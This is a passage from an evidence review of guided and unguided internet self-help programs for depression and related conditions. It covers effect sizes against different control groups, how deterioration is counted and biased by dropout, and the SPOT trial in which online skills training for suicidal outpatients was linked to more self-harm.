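| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 9 | 0.77 | 0.59 (0.13 to 1.05) | too little data |
| Specific phobias | 5 | 1.11 | too little data | too little data |

Many of these effects look large because of the control groups. Of the 168 trials, 116 used a waiting list and only 31 used usual care. When Harrer and colleagues kept only the comparisons with usual care, the overall effect on depression fell from 0.62 to 0.41, and the effect of unguided programs fell from 0.72 to 0.38. In the analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, unguided programs beat a waiting list by 2.5 points but usual care by only 0.9, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit came from the choice of control group.

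Insomnia is the exception, as unguided programs did as well against usual care as against other comparison groups, perhaps because usual care for poor sleep offers little. The prediction interval for a future trial against usual care ran from 0.33 to 1.47, so a new program of this type should work too. Even against a sham app, a Japanese phone program for insomnia had an effect of 0.79. These trials provide some support for other tools that deliver the same sleep treatment. In depression, by contrast, the prediction interval for unguided programs against usual care ran from −0.35 to 1.11, so a new program could well have no effect.

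Harrer and colleagues also rated each trial's risk of bias, the chance that its methods distorted its result, for example because many participants never returned their questionnaires. They rated the risk as low in only 23 of the 168 trials. When they analyzed only those trials, unguided programs had no statistically significant effect on any disorder.

Harrer and colleagues could run the check for only two disorders, depression and insomnia, with two results for each. The depression results averaged 0.56, much the same as in the full set, but with so little data the interval ran from −2.79 to 3.91, which is too wide to show whether unguided programs work or fail in good trials. After two decades of trials, unguided programs have very little high-quality evidence behind them, whereas guided programs for depression kept a significant effect of 0.57 over eight results.

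### What it costs to remove the helper

In the depression row of the table, unguided programs did slightly better than guided ones, though removing a coach is unlikely to explain the difference. Harrer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of guidance with a regression, which predicts each trial's result from features such as its country, type of therapy, control group and participants' average age. They estimated that removing human guidance reduced the benefit by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Yet two trials that tested both versions of one program against a waiting list found reductions of 0.27 and 0.48. If scores on the PHQ-9 have a standard deviation of 5, the reduction is a quarter of a point according to the regression and as much as 2.4 points according to the trials.

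The higher figures are less reliable than they look. The 0.48 comes from a trial of deprexis that, by Karyotaki and colleagues' count, divided 76 people among three groups. The unguided version had an effect of 0.65 and the guided version 1.13, and the intervals around these effects overlap heavily. The 0.27 comes from a trial of the program Selfapy, and Harrer and colleagues rated that trial at high risk of bias.

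Larger sets of direct comparisons give lower figures. *Man vs. machine* (2022) pooled 31 trials with 6,215 participants and found that human guidance reduced symptoms more than automated guidance, with an effect size of 0.11. The counsellors' qualifications made no difference. The 0.6-point difference in Karyotaki and colleagues' five direct comparisons also converts to about 0.11. *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression* reports a difference of 0.15 in a trial of 316 people who received the same program with or without guidance.

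The figure is somewhat higher for eating disorders. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (Linardon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten trials that compared guided with unguided self-help and found a difference of 0.26 in favour of guidance (interval 0.13 to 0.39). The ten results were very consistent. The paper also cites a similar analysis of anxiety disorders that found a gain of 0.16 from guidance. Together, the randomised comparisons suggest that removing the helper reduces the benefit by roughly 0.1 to 0.25.

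That range is still two to five times the regression's 0.05. Harrer and colleagues suggest that one reason is confounding, meaning that guided and unguided trials differ in other ways that also affect results. Their regression did not include how ill participants were, although Karyotaki and colleagues found severity to be the main factor in how much guidance adds. Researchers also tend to give support to the people who need it most. In a German deprexis trial with 1,013 participants, only those who scored above 9 on the PHQ-9 received support, so comparing guided with unguided patients would mix the effect of support with the effect of more severe depression.

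### Reminders and interviews as hidden support

Automated reminders may also narrow the gap, since Harrer and colleagues' unguided programs could include them. Purely unguided programs had an effect of 0.47 in depression, against 0.62 for all programs together. The effects were 0.74 against 0.94 in insomnia, and 0.19 against 0.57 in post-traumatic stress. Only 17 trials tested purely unguided programs in these three disorders, and those trials differ from the rest in other ways, so the missing reminders may not fully explain the smaller effects.

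A 2026 network meta-analysis of 141 depression trials with 32,197 participants divided support into seven levels. Compared with usual care, programs with individual therapeutic support had an effect of 0.42. Automated messages did about as well (0.30) as brief standard feedback from a coach (0.31). Programs with only technical help had an effect of 0.15, with an interval that included zero. Programs with no support of any kind did no worse than those with technical help, which is hard to explain unless the trials differed in other ways that affected the results.

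Interviews before the program may be another form of hidden support. Someone who has spent an hour telling a psychologist about her symptoms, and heard that the program suits her, may take it more seriously. Krieger, Bur and colleagues (2023), in *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression*, sorted programs from 56 trials by whether participants had a diagnostic interview beforehand, guidance during the program, both or neither. They adjusted for how much care the control groups received.

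| Human contact | Effect on depression | Share of program completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 41% |
| Interview beforehand only | 0.48 | 62% |
| Guidance during the program only | 0.47 | 62% |
| Both | 0.57 | 66% |

These figures resolve much of the conflict. Harrer and colleagues accepted only patients with a diagnosis from a clinical interview, so even their unguided programs belong in the row for an interview beforehand. The gap between that row and the row for both kinds of contact is 0.09, close to the regression's 0.05, while the gap between no contact and both kinds is 0.35. People who have already talked to a clinician seem to lose little benefit without a coach, but an app's users usually have neither a clinician nor a coach.

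Experiments give less support to this explanation. Krieger and colleagues compared different trials, and those with interviews may have screened out people whom the program did not suit. When researchers randomly gave some participants an interview in a trial for mild to moderate depression, apparently the same trial that yielded the 0.15 above, the interview had no effect of its own. People who had the interview and then no guidance did worst. Krieger and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt they had been assigned the less desirable treatment. In a trial for social anxiety, an interview did not affect anxiety but did affect depressive symptoms, general distress and use of the program. In a trial for alcohol misuse, it did not affect drinking.

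The 2026 network meta-analysis better fits the idea of hidden support. In trials with human contact beforehand, the level of support made no significant difference. In trials without such contact, individual therapeutic support outperformed the other formats by 0.32 to 0.68.

### How much of the program people use

Guidance has a clearer effect on whether people do the exercises than whether they feel better. Karyotaki and colleagues found that, in the trials that reported completion, guided users finished an average of 76% of their sessions and unguided users 54%. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions for mental health* (2022) pooled 22 studies and found that guidance raised the rate of full completion by 12%. In *Man vs. machine*, human guidance had an advantage over automated guidance of 0.26 to 0.29 on use, more than twice its advantage on symptoms.

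The evidence is mixed on whether unguided programs would match guided ones if people used them more. In a later analysis of the trial for mild to moderate depression, greater use and the bond with the helper each independently accounted for part of the benefit of guidance. In eating disorders, Linardon and colleagues found that guided programs improved symptoms more than unguided ones, but dropout from the study did not differ. *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)* describes a trial for people with persistent physical symptoms, in which therapists sent each guided participant about 16 messages. Guided participants handed in an average of 7.5 homework assignments and unguided participants 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

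More material does not seem to make unguided programs more effective. *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms* reports a large trial of two unguided programs, one based on CBT and the other on exploring emotions. Participants in both improved more than people on a waiting list, even though many used the programs little or left the study. Extending the programs from 8 weeks to 16 did not improve results, and neither did adding a forum where participants could talk to each other.

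The choice of exercises may matter more than having a helper. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021) compared the components of programs across 76 trials. Adding behavioural activation, which gets people to plan and do rewarding activities, was associated with PHQ-9 scores falling a further 1.8 points. Adding relaxation was associated with scores 1.2 points worse. Both differences are larger than the 0.8 points that Karyotaki and colleagues attribute to a helper, but their intervals were wide and the paper describes the evidence as only suggestive. Makers of calming apps for people with low mood may want to consider the relaxation result before choosing exercises.

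### What to expect from a new tool

A new unguided tool for low mood should be expected to have an effect of about 0.2 against usual care and about 0.4 against a waiting list. Dividing Karyotaki and colleagues' differences by the spread of their participants' scores gives 0.16 and 0.41, respectively. The main regression by Krieger and colleagues predicts 0.16 and 0.40 for a program with no human contact. The two analyses share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

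Some estimates against usual care are higher than 0.16, but Harrer and colleagues' 0.38 comes from diagnosed and interviewed patients, and the 0.30 for automated support comes mostly from trials in which someone spoke to participants first. Rounding 0.16 up to 0.2 makes some allowance for these estimates. A much higher figure would assume that an app's users will behave like trial participants. Harrer and colleagues also found effects 0.23 smaller for phone programs than for web programs, which is another reason for caution about an app, although the difference was just short of statistical significance.

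Effects are similar in other conditions when the control group receives something. Linardon and colleagues found that unguided programs for eating disorders had an effect of 0.51 against a waiting list and 0.18 against other controls, such as general self-help books or usual care. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* pooled results for programs that teach mindfulness or acceptance of difficult thoughts, some guided and some not. Their effect on anxiety was 0.47 against inactive controls and 0.16 against active ones.

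With an effect of 0.2, or about one point on the PHQ-9, the average user would end up better off than 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the program had no effect. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the 0.22 they found without human contact is clinically relevant. They would reserve such programs for prevention, minimal symptoms or people who prefer to work alone. Karyotaki and colleagues are more optimistic, because an unguided program can reach far more people at low cost. Both positions are reasonable, since a one-point gain can be worthwhile across a million users even if most of them find it disappointing.

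People without symptoms will probably gain less. In four trials open to anyone, Linardon and colleagues found that unguided programs had an effect of 0.18 on worries about weight and shape, and 0.03 on eating disorder symptoms overall. For insomnia, a maker can reasonably expect an effect much larger than 0.2 if the tool delivers the treatment tested in the insomnia trials.

The older trials also suggest that an AI self-help tool that matched a human helper in every respect would raise the expected gain over usual care from 0.9 PHQ-9 points to 1.7, though the extra gain would probably fade within months. If a first trial of such a tool reports an effect size of 0.6 or more on low mood, it would be sensible to check for a waiting-list control group, a small sample or heavy dropout before crediting the software.

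## How many people got worse, and how that is counted

Some users can get worse even when the average gain is one point on the PHQ-9. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, counted how many did in 13 trials of unguided programs for depression, using the records of 3,805 participants. By the end of the program, 5.8% of the people offered one had deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the people in control groups. This difference is weaker evidence of a protective effect than it appears, mainly because more than a quarter of the people offered a program never returned the final questionnaire.

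### The reliable change index

Someone who scores 12 on the PHQ-9 may score 14 a few days later without being any more depressed, because she slept badly or read a question differently. To count the people who got worse, researchers need a threshold that such fluctuations rarely cross. Most use the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax set out in 1991. It divides the change in a person's score by the change that measurement error typically produces. If the result is beyond 1.96 in the direction of worse symptoms, researchers count the person as reliably deteriorated.

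The calculation starts with the questionnaire's reliability, which shows how closely people's scores agree when they fill it in twice and nothing has changed in between. For the PHQ-9, Karyotaki and colleagues used a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so 84% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and 16% from error. PHQ-9 scores at the start of their trials had a standard deviation of 5.4, which squared gives a variance of 29.2. Error accounts for 16% of that, or 4.7, and the square root of 4.7 gives a typical error of about 2.16 points in a single score.

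Deterioration involves two scores, one before the program and one after, and both contain error. The two error variances add up to 9.3, and the square root of that is 3.05 points. If nothing but error is at work, 95% of differences between the two scores should fall within 1.96 times this figure, or about 6 points either way. In one line:

threshold = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability)) = 1.96 × 5.4 × √0.32 ≈ 6.0

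A rise from 12 to 18 therefore counts as reliable deterioration, but a rise from 12 to 17 does not. Because of measurement error, about 2.5% of people whose depression had not changed would still score at least 6 points worse. The threshold also works poorly at the ends of the scale. Someone who starts at 22 or higher cannot be counted as deteriorating, because the PHQ-9 stops at 27. Someone who goes from 3 to 9 is counted, although 9 is still below the usual cutoff for probable major depression.

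The six-point threshold depends on which measure of reliability the researchers choose. A common alternative, Cronbach's alpha, measures how well the nine answers agree with one another on a single occasion. It is about 0.89 for the PHQ-9, which would lower the threshold to 5 points. *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021) reported agreement of only 0.72 between patients' scores at assessment and at the start of treatment at an Australian online clinic, which would raise the threshold to 8 points.

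The threshold also depends on who takes part in the trial. Kerber, Beintner and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, tested a German app called MindDoc with 1,045 adults and excluded anyone with severe symptoms, so the standard deviation was only 3.7. The formula then gives a threshold of 4.1, so a rise of 5 whole points would count as deterioration. A woman who went from 10 to 15 would have deteriorated by the standards of that trial, but not in a trial open to people with severe depression. Karyotaki and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each of their 13 trials, so the same rise may have counted as deterioration in one and not in another.

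### Stricter and looser counts

Researchers also use definitions of worsening other than the reliable change index. Karyotaki and colleagues also counted everyone whose score rose by at least one point. In *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016) pooled 18 trials of guided programs and also counted everyone whose score rose by at least half. Kerber and colleagues counted people whose worsening reached the minimal important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients, and separately counted everyone who worsened at all.

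| Programs | Definition of worsening | Program group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 13 trials | Beyond the reliable change threshold | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Unguided, 13 trials | Any rise of 1 point or more | 26.2% | 35.3% |
| Guided, 18 trials | Beyond the reliable change threshold | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Guided, 18 trials | Rise of at least half the starting score | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| MindDoc app, 1 trial | At least the minimal important difference | 7.9% | 13.0% |
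| MindDoc app, 1 trial | Any worsening | 27.6% | 44.4% |

The program groups did better on every measure, but the share of people who got worse depends heavily on the measure used. A journalist could report that one in four users of unguided programs gets worse, and a maker could report one in seventeen, both citing the same paper.

The one-in-four figure is mostly noise. With a typical error of 3.05 points in the difference between two PHQ-9 scores, about 43% of people whose depression had not changed would still score at least a point higher the second time. The share in the control groups was lower, at 35.3%, because they too improved on average. The rule based on half the starting score treats mild and severe depression unequally. On the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), which runs to 63, a person who starts at 12 must rise by 6 points to count as worse, while one who starts at 30 must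 rise by 15. The reliable change index is the best of these definitions for comparing groups, provided that researchers choose the reliability figure before they see the results.

Researchers can also ask participants whether they got worse and whether they blame the program. *Examining an entirely self-guided transdiagnostic internet-delivered intervention 'in the wild'* reports that in a trial of a program with no human support, 12% of participants said their symptoms had worsened, but only 2% held the program responsible. People may blame a program for a decline that would have happened anyway, or fail to notice that it contributed to one, so their answers are useful as a warning sign but cannot replace a control group. Symptom scores miss other harms, such as putting off a visit to the doctor.

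### The pooled results

Few single trials are large enough to show a difference in deterioration. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, for example, is a 2026 report of a trial with socially anxious students. Three months after the program, deterioration was 9.4 percentage points less common among its users than on the waiting list, but the interval ranged from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common. Pooling individual records from many trials solves this problem by providing a larger sample.

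The odds ratio for deterioration in the unguided programs was 0.62, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.83. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds are the number of people who deteriorated divided by the number who did not. In the program groups, 58 of every 1,000 people deteriorated and 942 did not, so the odds were 0.062. In the control groups, the odds were 91 to 909, or 0.100. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.62. Access to a program meant that 33 fewer people in every 1,000 deteriorated.

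Guided programs did somewhat better against their own control groups. Among the 2,079 people in Ebert and colleagues' data, 3.36% of those with a guided program deteriorated, compared with 7.60% of controls. The relative risk, which is the guided group's rate divided by the control group's rate in each trial and then pooled across trials, was 0.47 (interval 0.29 to 0.75).

The evidence on phone apps is weaker. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found 171 trials of mental health apps but could pool deterioration rates from only 13 groups of app users. On average, 6.7% of them deteriorated (interval 4.3% to 10.1%), and the rates varied widely between groups. The odds ratio for deterioration compared with the control groups was 0.79 (interval 0.62 to 1.01). The apps may have reduced deterioration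 a little or not at all, but a large average increase looks unlikely in the trials that counted deterioration.

*Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* (Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, was also inconclusive. It pooled records from nine trials of internet programs, some guided and some not, for depression during pregnancy or the year after birth. The programs improved symptoms on average, but the odds ratio for reliable deterioration was 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.32. The analysis included 1,094 participants, and too few of them deteriorated for it to detect a modest difference in either direction.

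The lower rates of worsening in the program groups may reflect little more than the average benefit. Suppose that changes in people's scores follow a bell curve and that a program moves everyone a quarter of a standard deviation toward improvement. Reliable deterioration would then fall from 9.1% to 5.7%, and any worsening from 35.3% to 26.5%. Those figures are very close to the results of trials of unguided programs, so the same small benefit for every user would be enough to explain both decreases.

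Even so, the trials cannot show that the programs harmed nobody. A program that prevented deterioration in 5 of every 100 people and caused it in 2 others would lower the total by 3, just like a program that prevented it in 3 and caused it in none. Group percentages cannot show which of these happened.

### Why the guided and unguided rates cannot be subtracted

The 3.4% and 5.8% come from different trials, with different participants, control groups and thresholds, so the gap between them doesn't show that removing the helper makes an extra 2.4 people in every 100 worse. The control groups' rates also differed, at 7.6% and 9.1%, and a helper can't explain that difference because neither group had a program.

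The two analyses used different thresholds for counting someone as worse. In their analysis of guided treatment, Ebert and colleagues required a rise of 7.63 points on the BDI. The formula gives 6.0 points with the standard deviation in their trials, 8.2, and the reliability that Karyotaki and colleagues used for the BDI in their analysis of unguided treatment, 0.93. On the CES-D, another depression scale, the guided analysis had the lower threshold, at 7.68 points compared with 8.4 by the unguided analysis's method. Some people would therefore have been counted differently if both teams had used the same rule.

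The control groups matter more. In the guided analysis, 17 of the 21 comparisons used a waiting list and none used usual care, whereas four of the 13 unguided trials used usual care. The other nine unguided trials used waiting lists, no treatment or placebo programs, and their odds ratio was 0.51. That is close to the guided programs' relative risk of 0.47 (the two measures are nearly equal when few people get worse), so much of the apparent advantage of guidance disappears when the control groups are more alike.

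Trials that randomised people to a guided or unguided version of the same program offer a fairer test. *Guided and unguided internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports that none of 60 guided participants deteriorated, against 1 of 61 unguided participants and 6 of 60 on the waiting list. In the SOLUS-D loneliness trial, Seewer and colleagues found deterioration in 2 of 98 people with a coach, 5 of 97 with automatic emails and 6 of 48 on the waiting list. Across the two trials combined, 1.3% of people deteriorated with guided programs, 3.8% with unguided ones and 11.1% on waiting lists.

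This fits the idea that a helper prevents some deterioration, but only eight people got worse, two with a guided program and six with an unguided one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. A coach who notices that someone is getting worse could plausibly help, but the trials so far neither establish this nor rule it out.

If 5% of a new chatbot's users deteriorate, its maker also cannot compare that with 5.8% and conclude that the chatbot is safer than older programs. The chatbot's users may have started with milder symptoms or answered the questionnaire sooner. The chatbot needs its own control group, with the same threshold for deterioration applied to everyone.

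### Usual care instead of a waiting list

The advantage of unguided programs was weakest against usual care, the comparison that matters most to a health service. The odds ratio for deterioration was 0.76 (interval 0.51 to 1.13), or 0.85 (0.50 to 1.44) among people who returned the final questionnaire. Both intervals include 1, so the trials did not show that adding an unguided program to usual care prevents deterioration.

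The four usual-care trials also did not show that it fails to do so. They randomised about 1,500 people, and the difference between their result and that of the other nine trials could be due to chance. The four appear to be the same trials that recruited some of their participants through primary care, so the weaker result may be due to the patients as much as to the control group. It does match the pattern for average benefit, which was also much smaller against usual care than against a waiting list.

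Karyotaki and colleagues suggest offering unguided programs in general practice as an alternative to watchful waiting, in which a doctor monitors a patient before starting treatment. The evidence supports the more limited claim that people with access to such a program did not deteriorate more often than people receiving usual care. That may be reason enough for a patient who would otherwise get no treatment to try a program.

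### The people who never answered

Of the 2,220 people offered an unguided program in these trials, 630 (28.4%) did not return the final questionnaire, compared with 347 of 1,585 (22%) in the control groups. Harrer and colleagues also found that dropout was commonly higher among people offered a program in their 168 trials. In the 2021 network analysis, Karyotaki and colleagues reported average dropout of 29% for unguided programs, 25% for guided ones, 22% for usual care and 19% for waiting lists. People on a waiting list have a reason to stay in touch because they still expect to get the program.

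Some people leave a trial because they feel better and others because they feel worse, and the 13 trials recorded too little about the reasons to tell which was more common. To keep everyone in the analysis, the researchers used multiple imputation, which replaces each missing score with a plausible value based on the records of similar participants. They repeated this 100 times so that the final result would reflect the uncertainty in the filled-in scores.

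Imputation of this kind assumes that, among people with similar records, those who left fared no differently from those who stayed. The name for this assumption, *missing at random*, is misleading because people need not leave at random. The assumption can hold even if more severely depressed people leave more often, as long as the records include how severe their depression was.

Suppose two 40-year-old women both start a trial with a symptom score of 14. One finishes at 11, and the other stops answering, so the computer fills in a score of around 11 for her. If she stopped because her score had risen to 20, the trial will probably record a modest improvement even though she got worse. Karyotaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such cases.

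As a check, they repeated the analysis with only the people who had returned the questionnaire. Deterioration was 6.1% in the program groups and 9.1% in the control groups, almost the same as before. This is weak reassurance, because leaving out the dropouts also amounts to assuming that they resembled everyone else. The imputation was also optimistic about the dropouts. The 71.6% of program users who stayed deteriorated at a rate of 6.1%, which accounts for 4.4 of the 5.8 percentage points. That leaves 1.4 points for the 28.4% who dropped out, so by the filled-in scores about 5% of them deteriorated, a slightly lower rate than among the people who stayed.

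#### How wrong the assumption would have to be

The program groups' advantage would vanish if about 17% of their dropouts had deteriorated, assuming that control dropouts deteriorated at the same 9.1% rate as the controls who stayed. At 9.1%, 202 of the 2,220 program users would have deteriorated. Of the 1,590 who returned the questionnaire, 97 (6.1%) had, so the other 105 would have to come from the 630 dropouts.

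The advantage would stop being statistically significant well before that, at roughly 10%, according to a simple calculation that treats all participants as if they came from one trial. It would persist at a higher rate if control dropouts had also done badly, as the table shows.

| Share of control dropouts who deteriorated | Share of program dropouts at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|
| 9% (same as the controls who stayed) | 17% |
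| 18% (twice as many) | 24% |
| 27% (three times as many) | 31% |

If dropouts from both groups deteriorated at the same rate, that rate would have to reach 42% to erase the program's advantage. Otherwise, the advantage disappears only if program dropouts did considerably worse than control dropouts. They might have, since someone who finds a program useless may lose hope, while someone on a waiting list still has something to look forward to. But people also quit programs because they are busy or bored, and quitting may not worsen their depression.

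Research on dropouts suggests caution but does not settle the question. Karin and colleagues examined 6,701 people who took a five-lesson online CBT course in routine care, 36% of whom did not complete the questionnaire after treatment. It was missing for 10% of people who finished all five lessons, compared with 95% of those who finished only one. People who did little of the course also improved less. Statistical methods that ignored how much of the course people did and how ill they were at the start underestimated the dropouts' remaining symptoms by up to 39%. However, Karin and colleagues estimated those symptoms from the records of people who did answer, and people who improve less have not necessarily got worse.

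Trials of unguided programs did not find that people who completed fewer modules were more likely to deteriorate. This is reassuring, but the estimate is so imprecise that finishing a whole program could have either halved or doubled the odds of deterioration. It also relies partly on scores that were filled in where data were missing.

Some researchers go to the other extreme and count everyone who dropped out as having deteriorated. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes two small trials that did so. In one, deterioration in the program group rose from 3% to 12.1%, and in the other from 0% to 11%, while the control group stayed at 0%. The same rule would reverse the result for unguided programs, with 33% deteriorating in the program groups and 29% in the control groups. Some dropouts almost certainly did not get worse, so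 these figures are upper limits rather than estimates. When many people drop out, a maker can greatly change the reported deterioration rate by choosing how to count them.

A more useful check is to estimate how far uneven dropout could have distorted the result. In the MindDoc trial, 41.9% of the app group and 37.9% of the control group were missing after eight weeks. Kerber and colleagues removed people from the group with less dropout until the same proportion was missing from both, first removing those with the best scores and then, in a separate version, those with the worst. The app's advantage on the PHQ-9 was 1.1 points in the less favourable version and 2.3 in the more favourable one. The app therefore still had an average benefit, at least under this method's assumptions. A similar analysis of how many people deteriorated would be more informative about safety.

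It is reasonable to believe that unguided programs did not increase deterioration in these trials. To cancel the programs' advantage, people who dropped out of them would have had to deteriorate at nearly three times the rate of those who stayed. The claim that the programs prevent deterioration is much harder to defend.

### Later months and other users

All 13 trials of unguided programs measured deterioration 6 to 16 weeks after people joined. Karyotaki and colleagues call for longer studies, and the trials of guided programs give some idea of what those might find. One to four months after the program ended, Ebert and colleagues still found less deterioration among program users than among controls (2.8% against 6.1%), but with too few people to rule out chance. Six to ten months after it ended, the rates were 6.0% for program users and 5.3% for controls. The relative risk was 1.17, with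 an interval from 0.49 to 2.87. The early protection may have worn off, or the 594 people in this comparison may have been too few to show it.

Most participants were volunteers who answered advertisements. Karyotaki and colleagues warn that these volunteers may differ from people who seek treatment, and that the results may not apply to patients in clinics. The trials' records also did not allow the researchers to test whether people with earlier episodes of depression, or symptoms lasting for years, were more likely to deteriorate.

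Three eligible trials, including both ODIN trials, are missing from the analysis. All three came from Clarke's group, and their published reports do not give deterioration rates. Their average results were similar to those of the other trials, so including them would probably not have changed the findings much.

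## Who should not use self-help without human support

Deterioration rates from trials are weak evidence of how a tool affects people whom researchers excluded. A maker might keep a group away from an unguided tool because researchers found that a similar program harmed such people, because trials left them out, or because they gain much less than they would with support. Harm is a reason to keep people away, absence from trials is a reason to test the tool on them under supervision, and a smaller gain may only be a reason to tell them about better options.

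| Group | Harm in trials | Left out of trials | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent suicidal thoughts | Yes, in one large trial with light coaching | Often | Little or no gain over usual care |
| Psychosis | Too few trials to show it | Usually | Unknown |
| Mania | Too few trials to show it | Usually | Unknown |
| Eating disorders | None shown | Mostly, except binge-eating disorder | Unknown, except in binge-eating disorder |
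| Post-traumatic stress | None shown | No | Probably |
| Severe depression | None shown | Sometimes | Yes, compared with guided use |
| Low education | A hint, in guided programs | No | No, in guided programs |
| Under 18 | None shown | Often | Possibly no gain for suicidal thoughts |

### The trial that found harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT), conducted in four American health systems. The trial randomised 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*).

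Patients in these health systems routinely fill in the PHQ-9, whose ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Each week a computer searched the records for adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and immediately assigned them to a group, before anyone had asked whether they wanted to take part. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), the trial's protocol, describes this as a modified Zelen design. The design shows what happens when a health system offers a program to everyone who might need it, including people who would never volunteer for a study. The researchers never contacted the usual-care group.

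A second group was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment for people who harm themselves that normally combines individual and group sessions. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of a painful emotion, acting against the urge that an emotion brings, and slow breathing. The site had teaching videos, worksheets and clips of people who had been suicidal. A coach with a master's degree in mental health sent a message after each visit to the site and reminders to people who stayed away. A third group was offered care management, in which a clinician regularly assessed their suicide risk by online message and encouraged them to get follow-up care. All three groups could use any other care they wanted.

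Few people used the training for long. Simon and Shortreed report in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* that 39% of the skills group ever visited the site or contacted a coach, 12% were still doing so after three months, and 2% after nine. Another 13% declined, and 45% answered none of three invitations.

Over 18 months, 206 people in the skills group harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 162 in usual care. *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (Psychiatric News, 2022) gives the rates as 3.92% and 3.10%. (The journal abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, apparently repeating the care-management figure by mistake.) These rates are higher than the raw counts imply, presumably because they allow for the quarter or more of patients whom the researchers could not follow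 for the full 18 months.

Self-harm occurred at a rate about 29% higher in the skills group than in the usual-care group (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events accumulate in two groups. The researchers used a 97.5% interval, wider than the usual 95%, because they compared two programs with usual care. The other program, care management, neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed (hazard ratio 1.07, 0.84 to 1.37).

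The difference is about 8 extra people harming themselves for every 1,000 offered the training. Most of those 1,000 never used it. If the offer alone had no effect on them, all the extra cases were among users, at about 21 per 1,000 users.

The result could still be partly due to chance, because the confidence interval nearly reaches 1. When the researchers counted only self-harm that led to death or hospital admission, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). With a broader definition that added unconfirmed cases, it was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Both estimates also suggest a higher risk, but neither is statistically significant. Contact with a coach might also have made people more willing to seek care or admit that an injury was deliberate, so that more of their self-harm was recorded. This would probably affect severe cases less, because people have less choice about going to hospital after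 a severe injury, but the estimate for severe cases was no smaller.

### Why the training may have done harm

The researchers suggest that some patients were dissatisfied with such a limited program and became "more discouraged". The pattern of use fits this explanation. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), risk in both program groups was highest among people who started but quit within three months, and lowest among those who declined to start. By Simon and Shortreed's figures, about a quarter of the skills group quit that early, compared with one in twenty of the care-management group. If disappointment caused the harm, the harm should appear mainly in the skills group, as it did.

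However, nobody was randomly assigned to stop using the website. Someone in crisis may stop using it and harm herself because of the crisis rather than the website.

*Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, a Mental Elf blog post on the SPOT trial, argues that four skills taken out of a full therapy may not work on their own. The editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* cites reviews in which a single session with follow-up care reduced suicide attempts, so brevity cannot be the whole explanation. In SPOT, most contact went one way, from coach to patient. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that a team without real-time feedback cannot know how a patient is receiving its messages, and should not keep contacting someone who finds them unhelpful. A chatbot gets immediate replies, but it may misread them and carry on.

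### How far the result carries

SPOT tested lightly guided self-help, in which coaches encouraged patients to practise particular skills. Nobody knows whether the program would have done more or less harm without the coaches. The patients had not asked for it, whereas people choose to download an app. Choosing it could make disappointment less likely, or more painful for someone who had high hopes for it. All the patients had access to specialist mental health care, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) notes that results might differ for people without it. An editorial published with the trial suggests that the way the researchers delivered the programs may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them.

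Trials of unguided apps for suicidal people have been more reassuring. Torok, McGillivray and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, gave 692 people aged 17 to 24 either the LifeBuoy app or a sham app with the same safety plan and mood tracker. LifeBuoy reduced suicidal thoughts, with an effect size of 0.48 after 60 days and 0.29 after 120. Suicide attempts or self-harm that led to a hospital visit affected 4% of LifeBuoy users and 9% of the sham group, although the main analysis showed no significant effect on self-harm.

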